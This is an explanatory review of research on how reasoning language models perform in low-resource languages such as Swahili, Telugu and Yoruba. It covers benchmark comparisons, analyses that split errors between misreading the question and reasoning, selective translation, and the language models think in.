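*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* attributes the low scores to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites weights that an older ability depends on. The distilled models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples that contained no Swahili or Telugu. The s1 models were trained on 1,000 examples, five times each, so there was much less opportunity to overwrite anything. The pattern across languages also fits this explanation, since the distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same as Qwen2.5-Instruct in German and 8 points higher in Japanese.

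The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek started from the base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not been through Alibaba's instruction training. The distilled models may score lower in Swahili and Telugu partly because they never had some of the ability that the instruction-trained models gained. Forgetting is still the more likely cause of a Telugu score as low as 14.4%, but a firm test would train copies of one model on increasing numbers of English examples and measure each copy's Telugu score.

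If forgetting is the problem, a developer could train on fewer examples or include more languages. Son and colleagues tried adding languages with a small mathematics model. They translated the questions and solutions in its roughly 50,000 training examples into 14 languages, which modestly raised its average score across four multilingual tests, from 20.3% to 22.3%.

### Harder exam questions in 29 languages

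School mathematics is close to what reasoning models practise in training. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of subjects, using translations of MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, into 28 languages. Each version has the same 11,829 questions, most with ten options. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the translations, other models checked them, and professional translators rated samples in 15 languages.

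The results include three matched pairs: DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and two Qwen3 models, each with thinking off and on. The prompts asked all the models to reason step by step and included five worked examples. The advantage here is therefore over ordinary step-by-step answers, not immediate ones.

| Language | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3-32B, off → on | Qwen3-235B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% → 79.5% | 71.8% → 74.9% | 73.5% → 80.7% |
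| French | 76.3% → 81.3% | 68.4% → 72.1% | 72.5% → 80.6% |
| Bengali | 69.8% → 66.6% | 57.1% → 66.4% | 67.7% → 77.8% |
| Telugu | 67.6% → 71.9% | 51.0% → 70.3% | 66.7% → 77.9% |
| Swahili | 63.4% → 75.0% | 46.4% → 56.7% | 56.3% → 70.8% |
| Zulu | 53.7% → 67.3% | 17.9% → 35.2% | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Wolof | 47.3% → 58.6% | 26.1% → 26.6% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| Yoruba | 47.7% → 57.0% | 25.7% → 18.8% | 40.2% → 49.3% |
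| Average of all 29 | 70.5% → 75.5% | 59.9% → 66.3% | 66.7% → 74.9% |

In Swahili, reasoning raised scores by more than 10 points in all three pairs, much more than in English. It narrowed the gap between Qwen3-235B's English and Swahili scores from 17.2 points to 9.9. Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle difficult languages better, and most of the table supports this. But the advantage disappears in some of the languages where models are weakest. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's Yoruba score by 6.9 points and barely changed its Wolof score.

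Some of these differences may reflect the form of the answers more than reasoning. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 69.6% in German, and it is hard to believe that this gap reflects what it knows. InternLM3-8B, a small model, scored 0.6% in Wolof, where random guesses among ten options would get about 10%, so most of its replies probably contained no answer that the marking program could read. R1's lack of any gain in English could also be due to the form of its answers.

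Xuan and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek built it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was also in the study, so different starting points can't explain the gap between the two. The distilled model scored 11.6 points higher than Llama in French, 6.6 higher in Hindi and 4.6 higher in English, but 0.8 lower in Bengali. It did not lose its ability in any language, as the Qwen-based models seem to have done in Telugu.

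OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how much extra thinking helps across languages, using professional human translations of the original MMLU. The card has no scores with thinking off, so it shows the effect of more effort instead of the reasoning advantage. From low to high effort, gpt-oss-120b improved as follows:

| Language | Low effort | High effort | Gain | Share of errors removed |
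|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 90.0% | +4.1 | 29% |
| French | 79.6% | 84.6% | +5.0 | 25% |
| Swahili | 59.9% | 72.3% | +12.4 | 31% |
| Yoruba | 49.7% | 62.4% | +12.7 | 25% |

Extra effort removed between a quarter and a third of the errors in each of these languages. Swahili and Yoruba gained three times as many points as English mainly because the model had three or four times as many errors to correct. In school mathematics, by contrast, s1 removed a much smaller share of errors in Swahili than in English. These gains also show that Son and colleagues' result does not hold for large models in general. Even the smaller gpt-oss-20b gained 14.5 points in Swahili and 4.9 in English.

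### Instructions, translation and users' votes

Exam results don't show whether thinking helps with other tasks people do in their own language. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests, in 14 Indian languages, whether models follow instructions that a program can check. It compares Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with thinking off and on. Thinking added about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap between English and the Indian languages at nearly every size, but it made almost no difference at 0.6 billion parameters.

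Reasoning improves command of the language less reliably. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on translation and on spotting grammatical errors in 30 languages. In the translation test, a model translated an English text into another language and back, and other models judged how much of the meaning survived. Thinking reliably improved these translations, but it helped less with spotting errors and made some models worse at it. Even the best model spotted errors poorly. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.36 with the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, linguists had chosen the sentences because leading models found them hard, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch.

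Users may not notice much of an advantage. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B. The thinking versions did far better on translations of the AIME, a mathematics exam, and on INCLUDE, an exam of regional knowledge. But they often did no better on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that multilingual exams mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. Across the six versions, rankings on the translated AIME almost matched those on an English AIME (rank correlation 0.94) but had almost no correlation with users' votes (−0.09).

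Six models are too few for precise correlations, and votes also depend on style and on what people ask. If most questions on LMArena are easy, thinking would help little in any language, including English. The comparison also covers only seven languages, all high-resource. That might explain why Skorobogat and colleagues found little difference between thinking and non-thinking versions in round-trip translation, while Burkert and colleagues, whose languages include Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, found a reliable improvement.

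### Where leading models stand

OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a fast model, GPT-5-main, and a reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking. Its system card compares both with o3, an earlier reasoning model, on human translations of MMLU. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, GPT-5-main scored slightly below o3 at high effort in every language. GPT-5-thinking scored slightly above o3 in eight languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and matched it in Brazilian Portuguese, so it beat GPT-5-main in those nine. Both models scored below o3 in the other five languages, which include French and German, so the comparison with o3 does not show which of the two was better there. The two models may also differ in more than reasoning.

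Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of its developer documentation, gives more recent scores on Global-MMLU. They are relative to English, so 100% would mean that a model did equally well in both languages:

| Model | French | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
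| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model, does almost as well on this exam in other languages as in English, even in Yoruba. The smaller models still do noticeably worse in Yoruba, and reporting their scores as percentages of their English scores makes the gap look smaller than it is. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, for example, its Yoruba score would be 78.3%, and it would make more than twice as many errors in Yoruba. Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, which made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score. Fable 5.2's gap in Yoruba is about that size, so its exact value is uncertain.

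All of these scores come from models thinking at maximum effort, so the reasoning advantage cannot be calculated from them. The small gap could come from thinking, from more or better training text in Yoruba, or from both. The gpt-oss results suggest that thinking contributes, since high effort reduced gpt-oss-120b's Yoruba gap from 36.2 points to 27.6. But o3 scored 78.0% in Yoruba at high effort, 15.6 points more than gpt-oss-120b at the same setting, so the score also depends heavily on the model.

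## Failures to understand the question

The simplest explanation for low scores in languages such as Swahili and Telugu is that models misunderstand the questions. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving reasoning models correct English translations of the questions. On mathematics and science questions, the translations closed most of the gap between the lowest-scoring languages and the highest-scoring one.

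### Dividing the gap between three stages

Kang and colleagues divide the work into three stages. The model first understands the question, usually by translating it into English at the start of its trace. It then reasons in English, as it usually does, and finally writes an answer in the language of the question.

The researchers could repair two of these stages. To repair understanding, they began the trace with a statement that the model understood the question as follows, then inserted the dataset's own English version. The original question stayed in the prompt, and the model continued the trace from there. To repair the answer stage, they read the answer from the trace instead of the final reply. They could not repair reasoning directly, so they attributed the remaining gap to it.

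Because the two repairs may overlap, the effect of each can depend on which comes first. Kang and colleagues therefore average over both orders, a method known as the Shapley value. Let N be the accuracy with no repair, T with the translation, A with the answer read from the trace, B with both repairs, and M the unrepaired accuracy in the model's best language. Then

gap = M − N

understanding = ½ [(T − N) + (B − A)]

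answer = ½ [(A − N) + (B − T)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − answer.

If the understanding or answer term comes out negative, they set it to zero.

PolyMath-Low, the easiest level of a multilingual mathematics test, has 125 school problems in each language. In Swahili, Alibaba's small reasoning model Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% with no repair, 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer read from the trace and 90.1% with both. Its best language was English, at 96.5%. The gap is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points, which divides as follows:

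- understanding: ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55 points, or 87% of the gap
- answer: ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25 points, or 3%
- reasoning: 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4 points, or 10%

The reasoning term is M − B, the remaining gap to the best language after both repairs. With 125 questions, its margin of error is about 6.1 points if the two scores are independent, so this small gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

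### Harder questions and other models

Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two harder levels of PolyMath, which go up to difficult competition problems, and on 257 science, engineering and mathematics questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a smaller version of MMLU-ProX. They also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the Swahili results, with the shares calculated from their scores.

| Test, in Swahili | Qwen3-4B, alone → with translation | Best language | Understanding share | gpt-oss-20b, alone → with translation | Best language | Understanding share |
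|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath-Low | 29.3% → 88.0% | 96.5% | 87% | 78.7% → 88.8% | 96.0% | 55% |
| PolyMath-Medium | 45.6% → 67.5% | 74.7% | 77% | 58.9% → 64.0% | 68.5% | 98% |
| PolyMath-High | 28.8% → 50.4% | 53.9% | 86% | 47.5% → 54.9% | 58.1% | 82% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 53.6% → 73.5% | 77.8% | 85% | 66.9% → 77.0% | 77.8% | 94% |

The reasoning share does not grow as the problems get harder, as it should if Swahili also weakened the reasoning itself. However, the 98% for gpt-oss-20b is inflated. Reading answers from its traces lowered the score by 6.6 points, apparently because the marking program rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The translation alone closed 5.1 points of the 9.6-point gap, or 53%.

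Larger models misread fewer questions. On the Swahili version of PolyMath-Low, four Qwen3 models, ordered by size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, scored 7.2%, 29.3%, 61.3% and 73.3% without a translation. With the translation, they scored 67.7%, 88.0%, 93.3% and 92.0%, a gain of 60.5 points for the smallest model but 18.7 for the largest. Even with the translation, the smallest model did not always report the right answer after finding it. It reached that answer in 79.5% of its traces but gave it in only 67.7% of its replies.

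The ability to translate into English also predicts the scores. Kang and colleagues had five models translate text from ten languages and asked GPT-4.1 to rate the translations. The ratings correlated at 0.951 with the models' scores on PolyMath-Low, measured relative to each model's best language. This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment with supplied translations, because a shortage of training text in a language could weaken translation and mathematics separately.

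### Detecting misreadings

If misreading causes the errors, a system could try to detect it and translate only where needed. Kang and colleagues labelled a question as misunderstood if the model got it wrong alone and right with the translation. Their best detector on PolyMath-Low was a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of the trace. For Qwen3-4B, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on misunderstood questions and on understood ones) was 85.5%. A baseline that used only how often each language caused failures reached 66.2%. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to judge the trace gave 71.7%, and asking the model itself gave 61.6%. The classifier was less accurate for gpt-oss-20b, at 75.4%.

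In selective translation, GPT-4.1 translates each question that the detector flags, and the model starts again with the translation in its trace. This raised Qwen3-4B's average on PolyMath-Low from 81.1% to 88.0%, with 19.3% of the questions translated. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%. When the detector used only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, selective translation still averaged 87.6%.

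The low translation rate mostly reflects the choice of languages. The system translated 86.4% of the Swahili questions and 3.7% of the German ones. Translating only the Swahili and Telugu questions would cover 20% of the questions and, by Kang and colleagues' figures, score 87.8%. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the same rule would score 74.9%, slightly more than the 74.3% for selective translation. Selective translation also barely changed gpt-oss-20b's averages, which went from 88.0% to 88.9% on PolyMath-Low and from 75.2% to 75.1% on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

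The detector may also mistake hard questions for misread ones. By the definition above, a hard question that the model happens to solve on its second try counts as misunderstood. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that, with Qwen3-8B, this kind of detector flagged 63.5% of the hardest PolyMath questions used in the study for translation into English, even when those questions were already in English.

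They instead trained the model to call a translator while thinking. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, which rose to 1.1 if the model had called the translator on a question where earlier trials showed a large benefit, and fell to 0.9 if the call was unnecessary. Qwen3-4B's average over four tests rose from 44.9% to 54.4% with 20.3% of the questions translated. Translating every question gave 55.4%. The trained model also distinguished between questions in the same language. In Zulu, it called the translator for 94.3% of the questions that the original model could solve only with a translation, and for 59.0% of those the original model could solve directly.

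### What else a translation might supply

An English translation also repeats the question and puts it in the language of most training data. Repetition explains little of the translation's effect: when Kang and colleagues restated English questions in English, Qwen3-4B's scores on the four tests changed by −1.3 to +1.5 points.

A model that already understands the question may still reason better when it is worded in English, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They looked for features in a model's internal activations that appeared when it solved problems in English or Spanish and were absent when it failed the same problems in a weaker language. They then strengthened those features while the model worked in the weaker language, without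 any translation. On the school-mathematics test MGSM, this raised Gemma-2-9B's score in Swahili from 75.6% to 79.2%, closing 26% of the gap with English. For Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 15.2% in Swahili, the method closed 6% of the gap.

These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and on one test, strengthening random features improved results in Vietnamese slightly more than strengthening the chosen ones. Neither model is a reasoning model, and both were prompted to work in the language of the question. The results are consistent with a second cause, but not a large one for models whose scores start as low as Qwen2.5-7B's.

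The errors are more informative. Kang and Kim had GPT-5.5 check every wrong answer on PolyMath-Low for a serious misunderstanding of the question. The test covered ten languages, which now included Yoruba and Zulu.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 1,250 | Misunderstood the question | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 433 | 358 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 346 | 292 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 157 | 92 | 65 |
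| gpt-oss-120b | 142 | 59 | 83 |

Misunderstandings account for nearly all of the difference between the weakest and strongest models, while the number of other errors hardly varies. In one Swahili problem, a family adopts seven kittens, one of its cats has three times that many, and another cat has 12. The trace from gpt-oss-20b shows confusion about the wording, but the model then tripled the 12 instead of the seven and gave 55 as a confident answer. The correct answer is 40. A misread sentence explains this error more naturally than weaker reasoning does.

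Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to think in different languages, then gave each copy the same tests in its training language and in English. Each copy kept thinking in its training language, so only the language of the question changed. The Swahili model averaged 67.0% on Swahili questions and 72.4% on English ones, although this training included no English. The gap was 3.7 points for Chinese and 1.3 to 1.4 for French, German and Spanish. Reading Swahili was still a handicap after training on roughly 10 billion tokens of it, but the handicap was much smaller than Kang and colleagues found.

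Kang and colleagues also use "understanding" more narrowly than usual, to mean getting the question into English correctly. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a problem in which someone sends two letters to each of several people. When the model reasoned in English, it misread this as two letters in total and got the answer wrong, but it answered correctly when it reasoned in the language of the question. Some failures to understand may therefore be translation mistakes by a model that could have understood the original.

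### Faulty questions

When a test question is badly translated, a model can appear to have misunderstood it, because giving the model the English version restores what the translation lost. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a problem that mentions 13 puppies with spots in English. The Chinese version left out the spots, so a model reading only the Chinese could not reach the expected answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that translation errors are associated with lower accuracy, even after accounting for whether models could answer the English original.

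Faulty questions can explain only a little of Kang and colleagues' result for Swahili. GPT-4.1's translations of the Swahili questions raised Qwen3-4B's score to 85.3%, close to the 88.0% it scored with the original English. GPT-4.1 could not have restored details missing from the Swahili unless it recognized the published originals. The gap was larger in Telugu, 80.5% against 87.7%, and either faulty questions or GPT-4.1's mistakes could account for it.

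Faulty questions and marking matter more in high-resource languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) corrected MGSM, the benchmark that PolyMath-Low takes its questions from, and improved the program that extracts numbers from the answers. These changes raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 98.4%. More than half of the increase came from handling French number formats, in which 2.000 can mean two thousand. This probably also explains why other models' French scores on MGSM looked oddly low.

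The same faults may account for some of what Kang and colleagues attribute to reasoning. Their formula assigns to reasoning 6.7 of the 8.5 points that Qwen3-4B loses in German, even though the model reasons mostly in English whichever language the question is in. Peter and colleagues' corrections cut gpt-oss-20b's gap between English and German from 5.6 points to 0.8.

The corrections did not remove that model's gap in Swahili, where it scored 81.2% compared with 99.6% in English. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had a gap of at most 2 points between their best and worst scores across the 11 languages. Peter and colleagues partly guaranteed this by retranslating or rewording questions that most strong models failed until the models could solve them. Still, leading models in 2025 seem to have had little trouble understanding school mathematics, even in Swahili and Telugu.

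### Beyond small models and mathematics

On hard tests, strong models fail for reasons other than misunderstanding the question. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the errors that Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages with thinking on. On translated AIME problems, most were errors of logic or calculation, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were. On INCLUDE, the regional knowledge exam, most were factual. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because the count includes errors on problems the model would also fail in English, and those errors don't contribute to the gap between English and other languages.

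The result on INCLUDE suggests that translation would help less when the model lacks a fact it needs. Translation can also remove useful clues. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in Portuguese about the main ingredient of chanfana, a Portuguese goat dish. A non-reasoning model working from an English translation assumed the dish was Spanish and answered lamb. It corrected the mistake when it was given the original question again before writing the final answer. Kang and colleagues' method keeps the original question in the prompt, which should reduce this risk, but they tested it only on mathematics and science.

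### The missing comparison with non-reasoning models

Kang and colleagues explain why a reasoning model does worse in Swahili than in English. They did not test non-reasoning models, so we can't tell from their results whether misreading also reduces the reasoning advantage. Suppose a non-reasoning model scores 80% in English and a matched reasoning model scores 90%, and both misread 40% of the Swahili questions and get all of those wrong. If they do as well on the rest as in English, they score 48% and 54% in Swahili, and the advantage shrinks from 10 points to 6.

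The advantage is often larger in Swahili than in English. Thinking may help a model read the question, because the model can try several translations in its trace and notice when one makes no sense. The advantage could also be larger just because Swahili scores have more room to improve. Giving both models in a matched pair the English translation would separate these explanations. If thinking mainly helps with reading, the advantage in Swahili should then shrink.

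*mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two systems in 43 languages, with no reasoning and with high reasoning. The differences between languages persisted with high reasoning. For one system, however, the test without reasoning used a different model, Claude Haiku. The study also did not supply translations to separate errors in reading the question from later errors.

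## The language the model thinks in

A reasoning model that gets a question in Swahili usually thinks in English and then answers in Swahili. Thinking in English mostly helps its accuracy. When researchers force a model to think in the question's language, it may lose little of its advantage over a non-reasoning model in French or German, but it can lose most of it in Swahili or Bengali. Thinking in English can also cause errors, because the model has to translate the question as it thinks and sometimes gets the translation wrong.

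### Where the habit comes from

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight reasoning models in eight languages. The two largest, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, consistently thought in English, and in over 90% of cases the reasoning and the answer were in different languages. A model sometimes thought in the question's language or in Chinese when the question was in Japanese or Korean, but it thought in English when the question was in Swahili or Telugu.

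The language a model reasons in depends partly on the language of its training examples. The Qwen models behind s1 replied in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. After training on s1's 1,000 English examples, they wrote mostly in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were entirely English when the questions were in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese.

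Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit without any English examples. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this drift cross-lingual collapse. It describes three small models trained on school mathematics in five languages and rewarded for correct answers, whatever language they reasoned in. After training on Ukrainian problems, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's words in Ukrainian fell from 83% to 0.3%, and 97% were in English. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, including a sharp jump when it switched languages.

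The adjusted marks used in this kind of training explain the drift. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a Ukrainian question, 12 in Ukrainian and 4 in English, and three in each language are right. The average mark is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer gets an adjusted mark of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The English answers then average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26. The update makes English more likely in the next group of answers, so the drift reinforces itself.

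The drift depends on the model, the language and the difficulty of the problems. OLMo 2, whose training text was mostly English, switched to English in all five languages. Llama and Qwen did not switch in Chinese or Japanese. Llama switched in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the opposite. Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean while it trained on school problems, but only 14.5% when the training included harder problems.

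The switch to English did not account for all of the improvement. Llama gained 16.3 points on Thai school mathematics while still writing 84% of its words in Thai. The researchers repeated the Ukrainian training with settings that made the model sample unlikely words less often, which kept over 80% of its words in Ukrainian. The model then gained 10 to 12 points on school mathematics, compared with 17 when it switched to English. On competition problems, it gained less than 2 points, compared with 12.0 with the switch. But the stricter sampling also limits what a model can discover, so the switch to English may not explain the whole difference.

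DeepSeek met a similar problem when its first reasoning model mixed English and Chinese in its traces. For R1, it added a reward equal to the share of a trace's words that were in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered performance, with mathematics about the same and coding a little worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find traces in one language easier to read. But it optimized R1 only for Chinese and English, and it warns that the model may think, and even answer, in English when the question is in a third language.

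### Mixing and quoting

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models mix languages. The researchers identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero when all lines are in the same language and rises as they spread over more languages. On logic puzzles, R1's traces scored 0.02 for English questions, 0.08 for Chinese and 0.48 for French. Distillation from R1 raised the average for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.07 to 0.23, probably because the training data was mostly English and Chinese.

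Harder questions led to more language mixing. In the distilled Llama model, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Some of this increase may be measurement error, since language detectors are less reliable on lines that are mostly symbols, and college mathematics has more of them.

The preference for English probably begins before the model writes anything. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what token each layer would produce if it were the last. When the distilled Llama model was given Hindi puzzles, tokens in the Latin alphabet dominated, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers.

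When s1 uses another language within an English trace, it is mostly quoting the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* calls this quote-and-think. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. The model quotes the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, works out in English that the word for "that" refers to the blue fibre, and reaches the correct total of three rolls. It probably learned this from its training data, since 68.3% of the 1,000 English examples quote and discuss phrases in the same way.

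### Forcing s1 to think in the question's language

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* combined three methods to control the language s1 thinks in. In the system prompt, the researchers told s1 to think and answer only in the chosen language. They began its trace with a translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out." When s1 finished thinking, they added a translated "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they used the same methods to make s1 think in English.

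The 32-billion-parameter model complied almost completely, with 98.6% of its thinking in the question's language. On the school-mathematics test MGSM, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.5% in seven high-resource languages and from 80.8% to 73.4% in four low-resource ones. The first drop could easily be chance, because the two scores differed by 0.8 points even in English, one of the high-resource languages, where both conditions called for thinking in English.

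The next table compares these scores with those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the non-reasoning model in the matched pair. The averages and advantages are calculated from the published scores.

| Question language | Qwen | s1, thinking in English | s1, thinking in the question's language | Advantage, English thinking | Advantage, question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource languages | 78.5% | 90.4% | 89.7% | +11.9 | +11.2 |
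| Thai | 84.4% | 91.6% | 89.2% | +7.2 | +4.8 |
| Bengali | 82.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% | +8.8 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 56.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% | +12.0 | +6.8 |
| Swahili | 54.0% | 72.4% | 58.4% | +18.4 | +4.4 |

In the high-resource languages, s1 keeps nearly all of its advantage whichever language it thinks in. In the four low-resource languages, its average advantage falls from 11.6 points to 4.2 when it thinks in them. The figures for single languages are rough because each is based on 250 questions, but the losses in Swahili and Bengali are large. Training on English reasoning seems to have taught s1 a skill that it can use in French or German but only partly in Swahili.

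Weaker methods of control mostly failed in the low-resource languages. With the system prompt alone, compliance was 71.4% in high-resource languages and 6.2% in low-resource ones. Models can also slip back into English after starting in another language, as *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports for Japanese.

Thinking in the question's language did not reliably help s1 outside mathematics either, even though it might have made local facts easier to recall. On the translated exam Global-MMLU, it raised German scores by about 3 points in business and lowered them by nearly 5 in the humanities. In Bengali and Swahili, it lowered scores by about 6 points on average across subjects.

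### Separating reading from thinking

The researchers also gave the 14-billion-parameter s1 model questions in each of 11 languages and forced it to think in each of the same 11. Four of the 121 results show how much of the difficulty with Swahili comes from the question and how much from the thinking:

| | Thinking in English | Thinking in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4% | 84.0% |
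| Question in Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Changing the question from English to Swahili lowers the score by 35 to 40 points, while changing the thinking language lowers it by 10 to 15. Reading Swahili is therefore the bigger problem for this model, which is consistent with the experiments that supplied correct translations. Thinking in Swahili may lower the score somewhat more than the table shows, since a separate run with both the question and the thinking in Swahili scored only 36.8%. On French questions, the thinking language made almost no difference. The model scored 88.4% when it thought in English and 88.0% when it thought in French.

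Thinking in English gave the highest average score of the 11 thinking languages, at 84.4%, with French close behind at 83.7%. But for seven of the 11 question languages, thinking in a language other than English worked best. For English questions, for example, Chinese did best. These leads were at most six questions out of 250, and the best of ten alternatives will often beat English by luck.

*x1* (2026) trains models to choose a thinking language for each question. It builds on the finding that Qwen3-4B solves some problems in another language after failing them in English. But a second attempt in English would also solve some of them, so the change of language may not explain all of these successes.

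### The cost in tokens

Thinking in Swahili also takes more computation. When it thought in the language of the question, the 14-billion-parameter model used an average of 4,526 tokens for Swahili, compared with 1,553 for English and 1,270 for French. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* attributes the difference mainly to the model's vocabulary, which splits text in low-resource languages into more pieces.

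The vocabulary can't fully explain the extra tokens. When the model had only the system prompt, it didn't follow the instruction and reasoned almost entirely in English, but it still used 2,985 tokens on Swahili questions. So about half of the extra tokens seem to come from the difficulty of the question.

The 32-billion-parameter model used even more tokens when it thought in Telugu, averaging 7,036 with a thinking budget of 8,000. It probably reached that limit on some questions, which could account for part of its lower score.

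### Harder questions and other models

Tam and colleagues found larger losses than those in the s1 experiments. They used 500 machine-translated competition problems (MATH-500) and controlled the thinking language by writing the first word or phrase of the trace. Averaged over their four models, thinking in the question's language lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 85.9% in Chinese, from 70.0% to 46.2% in Telugu and from 57.4% to 25.9% in Swahili. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the Swahili score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

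Their method may exaggerate some of these losses. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, fell from 80.2% to 46.8% in Spanish, a high-resource language. Its Spanish traces began with "Primero" ("First"), which sounds like the start of a textbook solution, while its English traces began with "Okay". In a related test on English problems, the model checked its work about 7.3 times per trace after the English opening and 0.3 times after the Spanish one. The Spanish opening may have kept the model from using the long, self-correcting style it learned in reasoning training. QwQ-32B showed no loss in Spanish, scoring 93.2% when it thought in Spanish and 92.2% when it thought in English.

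*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* also found that thinking in English usually gives more correct answers. The difference was much larger on GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science test, than on school mathematics. The English traces also contained more checking, backtracking and intermediate goals.

Wang and colleagues restricted the script a model could think in, rather than the language, by blocking every token from other writing systems. On Hindi logic puzzles, restricting distilled R1 models to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, while Hindi script gave the worst results. But accuracy fell when models had to use Chinese characters for French puzzles or Latin script for Chinese ones. Forcing a switch does not help a model that can already reason in the language of the question.

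Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most notable exception in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested eight models on a translated MMLU, first asking them to think in the question's language and then forcing them to with an opening phrase. The 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1 mostly did not comply when asked. Forcing it raised its accuracy in most of the 14 languages other than English, and its average rose from 67.5% to 70.2%. In Bengali, accuracy rose from 51% to 62% as the share of the thinking in Bengali went from 1% to 91%. Accuracy barely changed in Swahili and fell from 40% to 36% in Yoruba.

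Smaller models often lost accuracy in the same test. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 fell from 56% to 34% in Bengali. The larger model's gain is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues compared forcing the model to think in a language with a request to do so that it did not follow, rather than with a plain request to think in English. Still, the result suggests that a large enough model can think in some lower-resource languages without losing accuracy.

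*DeepSEA* (2026), which tested models in Southeast Asian languages, found a similar pattern. Prompts that asked for reasoning in English did as well as or better than prompts written in the question's language, and the difference was larger in low-resource languages. The strongest commercial models depended less on English than open-weight models did.

### Training models to think in other languages

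Models might do worse when forced to think in other languages only because they lack practice, so researchers have also trained them to do it. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning with an added reward, either for thinking in English or for thinking in the language of the question. Models mostly learned to think in the rewarded language, but they generally scored higher with the English reward. The average difference was smaller on a broader set of tests, though some combinations of model and language still did much better with the English reward.

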